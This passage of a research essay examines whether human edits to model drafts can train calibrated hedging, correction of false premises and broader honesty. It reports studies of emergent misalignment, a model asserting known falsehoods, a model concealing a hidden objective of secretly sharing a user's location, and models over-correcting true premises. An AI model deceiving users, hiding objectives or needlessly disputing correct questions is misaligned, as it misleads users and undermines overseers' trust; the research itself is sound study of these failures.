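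Edits could supply part of what this training needs. The Brier penalty requires only a judgment of whether the claim was right, and a reader who changes 1912 to 1923 has marked the date as wrong. A developer could use these factual corrections to score the model's stated confidence and ignore any edits to the hedges.

Errors that readers fail to correct can make the model overconfident. In the simulation of patient messages, physicians sent roughly 40% of the faulty drafts unedited. If readers miss errors at that rate, 12 of the 30 false claims in the earlier example will look true, and the model will learn to state 82% instead of 70%. A developer who knew the miss rate could correct for it.

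### Building the hedge from the model's own uncertainty

An alternative is to measure the model's uncertainty first and write the hedge to match. The simplest version adds a prefix such as "I'm about 70% confident that" to each training answer. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the model states its confidence before it answers, and that number should equal the share of correct answers among many samples for the same question. Checking all those samples against the right answers takes a lot of work. A later version, *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, therefore trains first on how much the samples agree, which requires no right answers, and then adjusts the result with a small set of answers marked right or wrong.

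Prefixes solve the "certainly" and "possibly" problem only when the model's uncertainty shows up as variation between samples. Suppose the model answers 100 questions, gives the same answer to each question in every sample, and gets 70 questions right. The measured confidence is then 100% for those 70 questions and 0% for the other 30. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, imitation will teach it to output "100%" about 70% of the time and "0%" about 30% of the time. Averaging the targets over similar questions before training would fix this.

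Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers is also difficult because people interpret the same hedge differently. In one example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated the confidence of "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" from 45 to 65 out of 100. They rated a plain statement about where two people first met from 70 to 85.

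*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accounts for this spread by storing a range of perceived confidence for each hedge. A model then rewrites an answer so that its hedges match a target confidence, while keeping the answer's meaning. This is a minimal edit in the strict sense, with the target set beforehand. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues found that models use hedging words inconsistently, and that fine-tuning for faithful uncertainty improved the match between those words and the models' uncertainty.

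A single statement of confidence covers too much in a long answer. A biography may contain forty claims, and the model may know only some of them well. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to edit such answers claim by claim. GPT-4o split each answer into single claims, checked them against outside sources, and rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of uncertainty, so that "born on August 15, 1974" might become "I am not sure when she was born." It left the true claims as they were and joined everything back together.

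These hedges depend on whether a claim is true, as the editor's did in the example of 100 claims, so SFT on them could also teach the model to hedge at random. To deal with misplaced hedges, Yang and colleagues added a second stage, in which they made a bad version of each answer that hedged true claims and left false ones unchanged. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the good version to the original and the original to the bad one. The bad versions give the model examples of needless hedges, which the editor's 30 preference pairs lacked.

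The table shows the average number of claims per answer for one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, before and after both stages:

| Test | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Hedges after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Questions on 38 topics | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Subjects from real chats | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies this is a good trade, since the model made about 5 fewer correct claims and 21 fewer false ones. On the 38 topics, where most of its claims were already correct, it lost more than two correct claims for each false one it avoided.

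Many hedges were also unnecessary. The researchers counted a hedge as justified if the model got the fact wrong when asked about it directly. By that test, 55% of the Mistral model's hedges on the 38 topics were justified, as were 47.5% of a Llama model's. That is probably still much better than placing hedges at random, since only about 14% of either model's original claims on those topics were false. People rating the answers for helpfulness preferred a version trained with hedges in about 20% of the claims. A version trained with hedges in 60% was noticeably less helpful and less fluent.

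These hedges are more like small abstentions than statements of confidence. "I am not sure when she was born" leaves out the date, while "she was probably born in 1974" would keep it. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried both deleting doubtful claims and keeping them with a warning. They counted a claim as doubtful if it was among the quarter the model was most uncertain about, whether or not it was true. To measure uncertainty, they looked at the alternatives the model gave some probability to for each word in a claim, and calculated how much of that probability went to words that would keep the claim's meaning.

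Deleting those claims from the training answers raised the share of true claims in one Llama model's biographies from 50% to 71%. The answers also became less informative. Their score against a reference model, given by a GPT-4o judge told to ignore truth, fell from 15.6 to 10.0 out of 100. The share of true claims rose less for the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, from 50% to 54%. Becker and colleagues object that the deletions cover only what an answer explicitly states, although writing it may depend on other knowledge the model lacks.

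The warning version kept the whole answer and added a list of doubtful claims at the end. This didn't significantly change how true or informative the main answers were. The Llama model learned to list the claims it was uncertain about with 69% accuracy, where 50% is chance. But the list identified false claims with only 54% accuracy. The uncertainty measure itself rarely exceeded 65%, even with the best possible cut-off.

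Those two results matter for different goals. A model that lists the claims it is unsure of is honest in the sense that it doesn't imply knowledge it lacks, even if many of those claims turn out to be true. But 54% is almost useless to a reader who wants to know which sentences to check.

### Raters who mark hedges down

Well-placed hedges can make people less likely to accept a system's errors. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), users accepted 59% of a system's wrong contributions. When the researchers hedged exactly those contributions, acceptance fell to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty were right 69% of the time. They had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on errors, and they reduced acceptance of the correct contributions they were attached to from 87% to 49%.

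People who compare answers for training data tend to prefer the ones without hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt and found them in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts more often than texts that expressed confidence with phrases like "I'm certain".

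This evidence is only correlational. Writers and models hedge more when they know less, so some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse.

Tests on reward models can hold the content of an answer fixed. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model trained on these datasets only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones.

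Later reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of otherwise identical answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Leng and colleagues found that appending a higher confidence number to an identical answer also raises its score.

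Reward models can be repaired with fairly little compute. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between hedged and direct answers, then removed that component. Afterwards, each reward model favoured direct wording on questions where it could already pick the right answer, and hedged wording where it couldn't.

The raters' preference for plain wording is awkward because people read plain wording as confident, so a rater who prefers the version without "I think" is in effect preferring the more confident claim. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on "The answer is" about 90% of the time, as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

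### Do editors delete hedges too?

None of these studies examined how people edit. Editors may well share the raters' preference for plain wording, but they also have a better reason to remove hedges, because the finished text is theirs and its confidence should reflect what they know. Suppose the model writes "I think the library opened in 1923", and the editor finds that year in the town history. The editor is then right to delete "I think", but the model was also right to hedge, and training on the edit teaches it not to.

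Readers also remove the hedge when the model is wrong, because someone who corrects a hedged 1912 to 1923 has no reason to keep it. If the model put "possibly" on all 100 claims in the earlier example, a well-informed editor would remove it from the 70 true ones and the 30 corrected ones. Every preference pair in the log would then favour the version without the hedge, however well the original wording reflected the model's uncertainty.

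Editors who can't check a claim may leave the hedge or add one. Clinicians, for example, adjust how certain a diagnosis sounds, and their evidence often has the same gaps as the model's. Whether editors delete hedges probably depends on how much more they know than the model. To test this, researchers could insert hedges at random into drafts, give only half of the editors a reference source, and count how many hedges each group removed from true and false claims. If the editors with the source removed far more, developers would have good reason to leave changes in confidence out of the training data whenever the editor had looked something up.

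## Can edits teach a model to correct a false premise?

Suppose a user asks, "When did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prize in Medicine?" and the model's draft reads, "Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911." Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911, but never the medicine prize. A reviewer could correct the draft in at least three ways:

| Edit | Edited answer |
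|---|---|
| Swap one word | Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. |
| Add a sentence | Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She never won the prize in Medicine. |
| Rewrite the answer | Marie Curie never won a Nobel Prize in Medicine. She won in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. |

The second edit includes the word swap because the answer would otherwise both assert and deny the same prize.

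All three edits change only the answer, although the mistake began in the question. Training can still connect the corrected answer to the question, since SFT and DPO both adjust the probability of an answer given its prompt. But the edit record doesn't mark "Medicine" in the question as wrong, so the model has to infer the reason for the change.

A model can learn from the one-word swap that the 1911 prize was for chemistry. But the edit is also consistent with a worse rule, to answer the nearest question that has a true answer and ignore the user's mistake. Training a model to imitate the edited text reinforces that rule. A user who only wanted the year might read "1911" and still believe the prize was for medicine. A preference pair made from this edit doesn't directly teach the model to mention the mistake or to ignore it, because neither text mentions it.

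The added sentence shows that the reviewer wants the model to mention the mistake. If the reviewer swaps the word first and then adds the sentence, the last two versions differ only in the correction, but they still don't show when a correction is appropriate. The sentence might belong there because Curie never won the prize, because the question mentions a prize, or because it begins with "When did".

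The rewrite first differs from the draft at the third word, where it has "never" instead of "won", so training acts on the point where the model accepts or rejects the premise. The experiments on refusals suggest that such an early choice determines much of the rest of the response, though they didn't test false premises. The rewrite also adds the physics prize, which makes it less clear what the reviewer objected to.

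### Knowing, noticing and contradicting

To correct the question, a model has to know which prizes Curie won, notice that the question assumes something else, and choose to contradict the user. Knowing the fact is often not enough. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked four large models of the time, including GPT-3, whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. All four answered as if tigers laid eggs, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, they said no.

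In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which correction fails. They gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task with an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%. The researchers tried up to ten task wordings per claim, so a single wording would probably suppress fewer corrections than these figures suggest. The median number of wordings needed to suppress a correction was between one and four.

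They then measured how improbable the false words were to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The results with and without the task had a correlation of 0.96, and they conclude that the model registers the error either way. This is weak evidence, because unusual words would be improbable in both settings even if the model didn't recognise them as false. Chen and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention, in which they computed the average difference in internal activity between correcting and complying and added it to the model's activity while it was answering. Corrections inside tasks rose from 0% to 58.2%, although the model had received no new facts.

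A model can also go along with a claim that it has recognised as false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knows are false, if it is instructed to and judges them to be low-harm.

Edits most directly affect whether a model chooses to contradict a false premise. Training on the added sentence about Curie makes the model more likely to do so, and a model that already knows her prizes and has noticed the conflict may need little more. Edits can help a model notice false premises only if the training data also show which questions don't need a correction. They can supply missing facts, but only one at a time. A model that often trains on denials it can't support may learn to guess that premises are false, just as it can learn to guess dates.

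### Teaching models to object

Hu and colleagues built a dataset called FalseQA to test whether examples could teach models to use knowledge they already had. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, such as "How long has the Sun been transparent?", and explained what was wrong with each. They also minimally edited each question to create a second version with a true premise. For example, in a request to list software developed by Edison, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates.

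A question and its edited twin show which words made an objection appropriate, which edits to the answer alone do not show. In the Curie case, the twin would be "When did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", and the right answer would be 1911, with no correction.

The table shows the results for MACAW-11B, a question-answering model. The figures for true twins follow from the accuracy that Hu and colleagues report.

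| Training | False premises caught | True twins disputed | Ordinary questions disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 1% | 0% |
| 256 pairs of twins | 81.3% | 23% | 23.9% |
| 256 pairs, plus ordinary questions | 72.1% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 1,187 pairs of twins | 88.8% | 15% | 12.6% |
| 1,187 pairs, plus ordinary questions | 85.6% | 12% | 1.4% |

A few hundred examples were enough to make the model object to most false premises. But training on the twins alone didn't stop it from objecting to ordinary science questions, which came from a different dataset. Mixing such questions into the training largely solved that problem, and with the larger training set it lowered the score on false premises by only three points. It also limited the damage to the model's ordinary answers. Their word overlap with reference answers fell from 54.5 to 32.2 after training on all the twins, but only to 48.6 with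 the mixture.

These are old models and easy questions, and Hu and colleagues note that ChatGPT already handled such questions well in 2022. The mistakes people make in real questions are harder to correct. *CREPE* (2022) collected questions from an online forum and found false premises in 25% of them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, applied the FalseQA training recipe to this dataset with Qwen2.5-7B. The model corrected 24% of the false premises before training and 19% afterwards.

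Missing knowledge is a plausible reason for the failure, since a fairly small model may also miss a false premise that fooled the person asking. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models struggled to refute false premises even after training for the task. But in *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) report that training brought large gains in recognising false premises in questions about images, where the model can check the premise against the image.

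### Objecting to true premises

Wang and colleagues also tried the recipe on *Cancer-Myth*, a set of imagined patients' questions that contain false beliefs about cancer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89% of the false premises, up from 1%. It also disputed all 100 cancer questions whose premises were true.

The training data probably explains this. The false premises in training were all about cancer, while the questions with true premises came from a general science dataset. The model could therefore do well in training by objecting whenever a question was about cancer. An edit log could have the same flaw if reviewers concentrated on one subject and corrected only the answers that accepted a false premise.

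A model can also learn to deny a premise because of how the question is worded. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this fault to about 250 training examples such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer that denied the premise. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions about real inventions with ordinary answers, the false denials became less common. All of these models still rejected more than 90% of the false attributions.

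Models much newer than MACAW behave similarly. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 and 8 make 13, its reply called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. The model could evidently do the addition, so the fault lies in when it contradicts a premise.

Training on preference pairs made from ordinary edits carries a high risk of over-correction, where the model adds denials to answers that don't need them. When a question wrongly assumes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine, reviewers add "She never won the prize in Medicine" to the draft. They leave good answers to sound questions unchanged, and unchanged drafts produce no pairs. Every pair that involves a denial therefore favours the version with the denial. A developer can add the missing comparison by asking about Curie's chemistry prize and marking the plain answer as better than one with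 a needless denial.

Even a low rate of needless objections matters, because most questions have true premises. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13. Suppose training raises the share of false premises a model corrects by Δ and the share of true premises it disputes by ε. The change in its share of appropriate responses is then

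$$0.13\,\Delta - 0.87\,\varepsilon$$

which is positive only if ε is less than about 0.15Δ. If the MACAW results carried over to such a mix, training on all the twins would fix 10.4 responses in every 100 and spoil 11.0. With ordinary questions added to the training, it would fix 10.0 and spoil only 1.2. This counts both mistakes as equally bad, which may be wrong in medicine, where accepting a false belief can do more harm than a needless objection.

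Prompting involves the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues had a program optimise the instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, using either false-premise questions alone or a mixture of both kinds. On the cancer questions, without any supporting documents, the results were:

| Instructions | False premises corrected | True premises disputed or doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to answer | 29% | 0% |
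| Optimised on false premises only | 97% | 75% |
| Optimised on both kinds | 50% | 3% |

Including true premises prevented nearly all the needless objections but also lost much of the gain. The researchers traced the problem to weak fact-checking. When they asked Gemini 3 Flash to label individual premises about cancer as true or false, it recognised 93% of the false ones but only 33% of the true ones. Paired examples can teach a model to accept some premises, but not which ones to accept if it lacks the knowledge to check them.

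### Results for newer models

Models have improved at correcting false premises, though the tests differ too much for direct comparison. On *Cancer-Myth*, a deliberately difficult test, no leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, corrected more than 43% of the false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5 on a different test.

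BullshitBench asks models questions that make no sense. According to Steel's *Specialized agent benchmark*, a panel of three models judges whether each reply clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it or accepts it. Models accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time.

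All these rates cover only questions with false premises. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) also measures how often models object to true premises, in conversations about images. On average, models wrongly corrected only about 1% of the turns with true premises. Some also kept correcting false premises at a steady rate throughout the conversation, while others did so less often after the first. Models can therefore avoid over-correction, at least when they can check the premise against an image.

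### Getting reviewers to add the sentence

Correcting a false premise may be the global behaviour that edits express best, because the reviewer can do it by inserting one sentence. A refusal usually requires the reviewer to replace the whole draft, and "I don't know" removes the answer the user wanted. *AbstentionBench* counts correcting a false premise as abstention, but the corrected Curie answer still gives the user a date. The added sentence also improves the draft immediately, so the reviewer isn't discouraged by an awkward intermediate version.

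Even a reward based on how much reviewers edit can teach a model to correct a false premise. Suppose the correction is *n* words long, reviewers add it whenever it is missing and delete it whenever it is needless, and *q* is the chance that the premise is false. Reviewers then edit *qn* words on average if the model leaves the correction out and (1 − *q*)*n* if it includes it, so the model earns a higher expected reward by correcting the user when *q* is above one half. With abstention, by contrast, guessing could lead to less editing however likely the answer was to be wrong.

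But reviewers may overlook a missing correction more easily than a needless one. If they add it in only a share *s* of the cases that need it, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{1}{1+s}$$

With *s* at one quarter, the model should object only when it is more than 80% sure that the premise is false.

The share could easily be that low. The user who asked about the medicine prize presumably believes that Curie won it, and would leave the draft alone. A reviewer who knows better may anchor on the draft and stop after changing "Medicine" to "Chemistry", since that makes the answer true. Developers could ask reviewers to write down what each question assumes before they see the draft.

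## Can many local corrections add up to a broad trait?

Few human edits contain an admission of ignorance, a refusal or a well-judged hedge. The best argument for training on edits anyway is that models can learn more than their examples contain. A model trained on thousands of corrected dates and doses might become more careful about its claims in general, including on subjects nobody edited.

Local corrections could add up to a broad trait in two ways. Training on the edits could change a model's weights in a way that affects its behaviour everywhere. Or a model could read the edits, write down the rule behind them and follow that rule on later tasks.

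### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The second control is more informative because its code was nearly the same as the code in the original training. The broad effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author's intentions.

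Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of incorrect answers, but not after training on the matching correct ones. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. In mixtures of good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and at 75% for code.

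Training on good examples can also have broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. After training on the same amount of correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. The health result is encouraging for edits, because correct health advice contains no lesson about malice. But undoing a recent change is easier than making an ordinary model more honest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found rapid recovery at first, in a model trained on risky financial advice, but most of the effect vanished once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Edits often change the length of a text, so their apparent benefits could also come from length.

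Emergent misalignment also affects honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%.

### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice than a helpful one, so training on bad advice strengthens the features that represent such characters. Those features then affect answers on every subject. The researchers found one such feature, which they call the toxic persona. Increasing it made GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports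 this account by showing that removing a small set of such features from a model's activity during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. The paper also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to a new character. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The further a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format from advice to code, or from code to advice, also reduced misalignment by about half. If edits work the same way, corrections to clinical notes would mostly affect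 tasks that resemble clinical notes.

A third explanation is that training on false answers causes broader misalignment when the model still believes the truth. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with slightly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most wrong ones. The researchers then built pairs of datasets that differed in a single fact. Every model trained on a false version learned to state it, but some still represented the true version internally as more likely. Those models were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts after the researchers excluded one outlier.

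Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update can contradict a model's knowledge just as a false one can. If a model firmly represents 1912 as the library's opening date, training it on a correction to 1923 might have some of the same side effects as training it on a falsehood. They tested only false updates, and only with SFT, so this remains a conjecture. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of each false-fact dataset, so filters wouldn't catch the problem.

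### Admitting mistakes and admitting hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found a case in which honesty seemed to spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions they had written. The assistant answers the question correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

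The researchers tested the model on four long tasks with a secret objective, which it was told to keep confidential. In one, it had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. They then asked it whether it had a hidden objective and scored the answers with F1, which rewards catching real objectives and penalises false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, and it admitted to a nonexistent objective at most 1% of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

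The training data never mentioned hidden objectives, so this result is the best available precedent for teaching a broad trait through small factual examples. However, the objectives were in the model's instructions, so the result may not hold for goals that a model acquires in training. The model might also have confessed more often because it had become less obedient. After fine-tuning, it followed developers' instructions less often when they conflicted with users' requests (61% compared with 72%), although Li and colleagues doubt that lower obedience is the main cause of the confessions. The model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before.

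Two of their controls are particularly relevant to edits. In one, they trained the model on the admissions but not on the false answers that came before them. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. In the other, they used hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the broader honesty disappeared when the model learned to call that answer false, as an editor would, but much of it returned when the model learned to call the answer true, in line with its apparent belief.

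In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a version closer to editing. They again used GPT-4.1, training it on conversations that contained either wrong answers it had never given or its own mistakes. Training on answers it had never given reproduced the earlier near-perfect detection of hidden objectives, while training on its own mistakes led to much lower detection. In another test, the researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, told the model to defend that answer and conceal any error, and then asked whether the answer was true. After training on wrong answers it had never given, the model answered no 48 percentage points more often when the inserted answer was wrong than when it was right. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, the same as with no training.

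The stronger method seriously harms accuracy. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, the model trained on foreign mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own. Chaurasia and colleagues tried to explain why honesty spread less from the model's own mistakes, but couldn't. How strongly the model held those mistakes made almost no difference. They used a single model and mostly one training run per condition, so the comparison needs repeating. As it stands, it suggests that edits would be less effective at spreading honesty, because the mistakes in an edit log are the model's own.

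### What edits would need to have in common with these examples

None of these experiments used minimal human edits. Language models wrote most of the training answers, which were designed to be consistently wrong, insecure or honest. Text written by people may have weaker effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Human-edited drafts fall somewhere between these two kinds of text, since they contain some human writing but are answers to prompts and mostly in the model's words.

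A simple calculation shows how edits could still add up. Suppose a model can write as either a candid character or an overconfident one, and training shifts it towards whichever makes the edited texts more probable. If each edited text is 5% more probable from the candid character, 200 edits multiply the odds in that character's favour by

$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$$

even though no single edit is much evidence. Real training doesn't follow this formula, and 200 similar corrections aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence. But the calculation shows what the optimistic argument assumes, which is that the edits lean consistently towards the trait.

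Correcting many dates may not teach a model a broad trait such as candor. An overconfident writer and a candid one would both write "The Little Wenlow public library opened in 1923" if they knew the date. If the candid writer sometimes mentioned a source, the plain sentence would be slightly more typical of the overconfident writer, and many such edits would push the model toward overconfidence. The edits would also have to agree with what the model has learned. Otherwise they would risk both the harms of training on unknown facts and those that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe.

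### Writing the rule down

The other way to get from edits to a broad trait leaves the weights alone. The main example is Gao and colleagues' work on written descriptions of a user's taste. They call their framework PRELUDE, and their algorithm for it, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar past documents and retrieves the preferences it recorded for them.
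2. A language model combines these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and follows it when writing the draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is larger than a set tolerance, the language model writes down the preference that best explains it. Otherwise, the system records the description it has just used, as if the user had approved it.

The researchers tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played the user and had a hidden preference for each type of source, such as a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The table gives the total number of token edits, using the best version of each method:

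| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. These reductions were 37% and 78% as large as those from knowing the true preference. All the preferences concerned style.

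In principle, a written rule suits a broad trait well. "Do not state dates without a source" applies to every town, and a developer can read and correct it. But CIPHER would probably never write that rule. Changing 1912 to 1923 may alter only one token, and CIPHER would count that edit as approval if its tolerance were one token or more. CIPHER also looks up preferences only from similar documents, so a rule it learned from local history might never be applied to a medical question. When Gao and colleagues inferred one preference for all documents, summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all, which is unsurprising when users want a different style for each source. Honesty shouldn't vary by source, so a developer could keep a separate list of rules that always apply.

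Later work has found problems with the tests as well as the method. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) notes that some of PRELUDE's hidden preferences, such as "clear", barely affect the text because models write that way by default. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version with 30 human editors. Drafts improved over ten rounds only for the eight people whose system kept a written list of preferences, and those people seemed to have just cut sentences. The system recorded that they had shortened the text, but little about which parts they removed or why.

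*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system whose instructions for summarising edits forbid inferring the motives behind them. For emails, the instructions also tell the model to ignore changes of content, such as specific dates. This prevents the system from learning a wrong rule from a date such as 1923, but also from learning anything about honesty.

### Two rules that fit the same edit

Suppose a system did look for the reason behind the change from 1912 to 1923. "Get dates right" fits the edit, and so does "Do not state dates without a source", since the reader had the town history. For the next obscure library, the first rule favours the model's best guess, while the second favours leaving the date out. More corrected years won't decide between them, because an editor with either rule would make those corrections. Other cases could:

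| Draft | "Get dates right" | "Do not state dates without a source" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date; the reader has a source | Replace the date | Replace the date |
| Right date, from a document in the prompt | No change | No change |
| Right date, but the model had no source | No change | Add a caveat or remove the date |
| "I have no source for the date"; the reader knows it | Add the date | No change, or add the date with its source |

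The third case separates the rules best. Suppose an editor following the first rule adds a caveat to a correct but unsourced date 5% of the time, and an editor following the second does so 70% of the time. If both rules start out equally likely, seeing the editor add one caveat raises the probability of the second rule to 93%, while seeing the editor leave one such date alone lowers it to 24%.

Few people will make that edit unprompted, because it adds doubt to a sentence they know to be true. A developer who wants to know which rule editors have in mind will probably need to ask them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) suggests that asking helps. Its method infers people's preferences from their choices and states them in words, so that people can correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, with about 450 participants each, the corrections improved predictions of later choices.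 Those participants chose between options instead of editing text, but a writing assistant could similarly ask after an edit, "Was the date wrong, or should I not have given one?"

### An experiment with human edits alone

Misra and colleagues left a human study of their training methods to future work, and nobody seems to have tested whether human span edits change a model's honesty elsewhere. A direct test would start with a few thousand factual answers by an open model in two or three subjects. Editors would have reference sources and could change only spans, with no instructions about honesty. The researchers would then compare five versions of the model:

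| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Drafts | The answers before editing |
| Factual edits | The edited answers, without edits that add a hedge, an abstention or a refusal |
| All edits | The edited answers, with every edit |
| Added admissions | The drafts, with "I have no source for this" wherever repeated sampling shows that the model was guessing |

The factual edits are the main test, because none of them contains the trait. The version trained on unedited drafts is a necessary control, because a rise in honesty scores after training on edits might not come from the edits. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), training on ordinary chat data also produced high honesty scores. Training on the added admissions shows whether the tests can detect an improvement when the data do contain the trait. Answers in all the training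 sets should have similar lengths. The researchers should train each version several times and repeat the comparison with SFT and with a preference method that keeps the edited text probable.

The tests should cover subjects the editors never saw, at varying distances from the training data. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark would measure honesty, and pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions would measure whether the model abstains at the right times. The tests should also measure capability, coherence and refusal, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports alongside misalignment. Detecting a rise in honesty from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 questions per version.

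Local corrections would have added up to a broad trait if factual edits made the model more honest on distant subjects than unedited drafts did, and made it abstain more only on the unanswerable questions. If it abstained more on the answerable questions too, it would have learned caution instead. If only the last two versions improved, somebody would have to write the honest sentence before a model could learn it. The researchers could also separate out the factual edits whose corrected fact the model already favoured in repeated sampling. If only those edits raised honesty, a developer could filter an existing log in the same way before training on it.

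## How do edits compare with rankings, critiques and scores?

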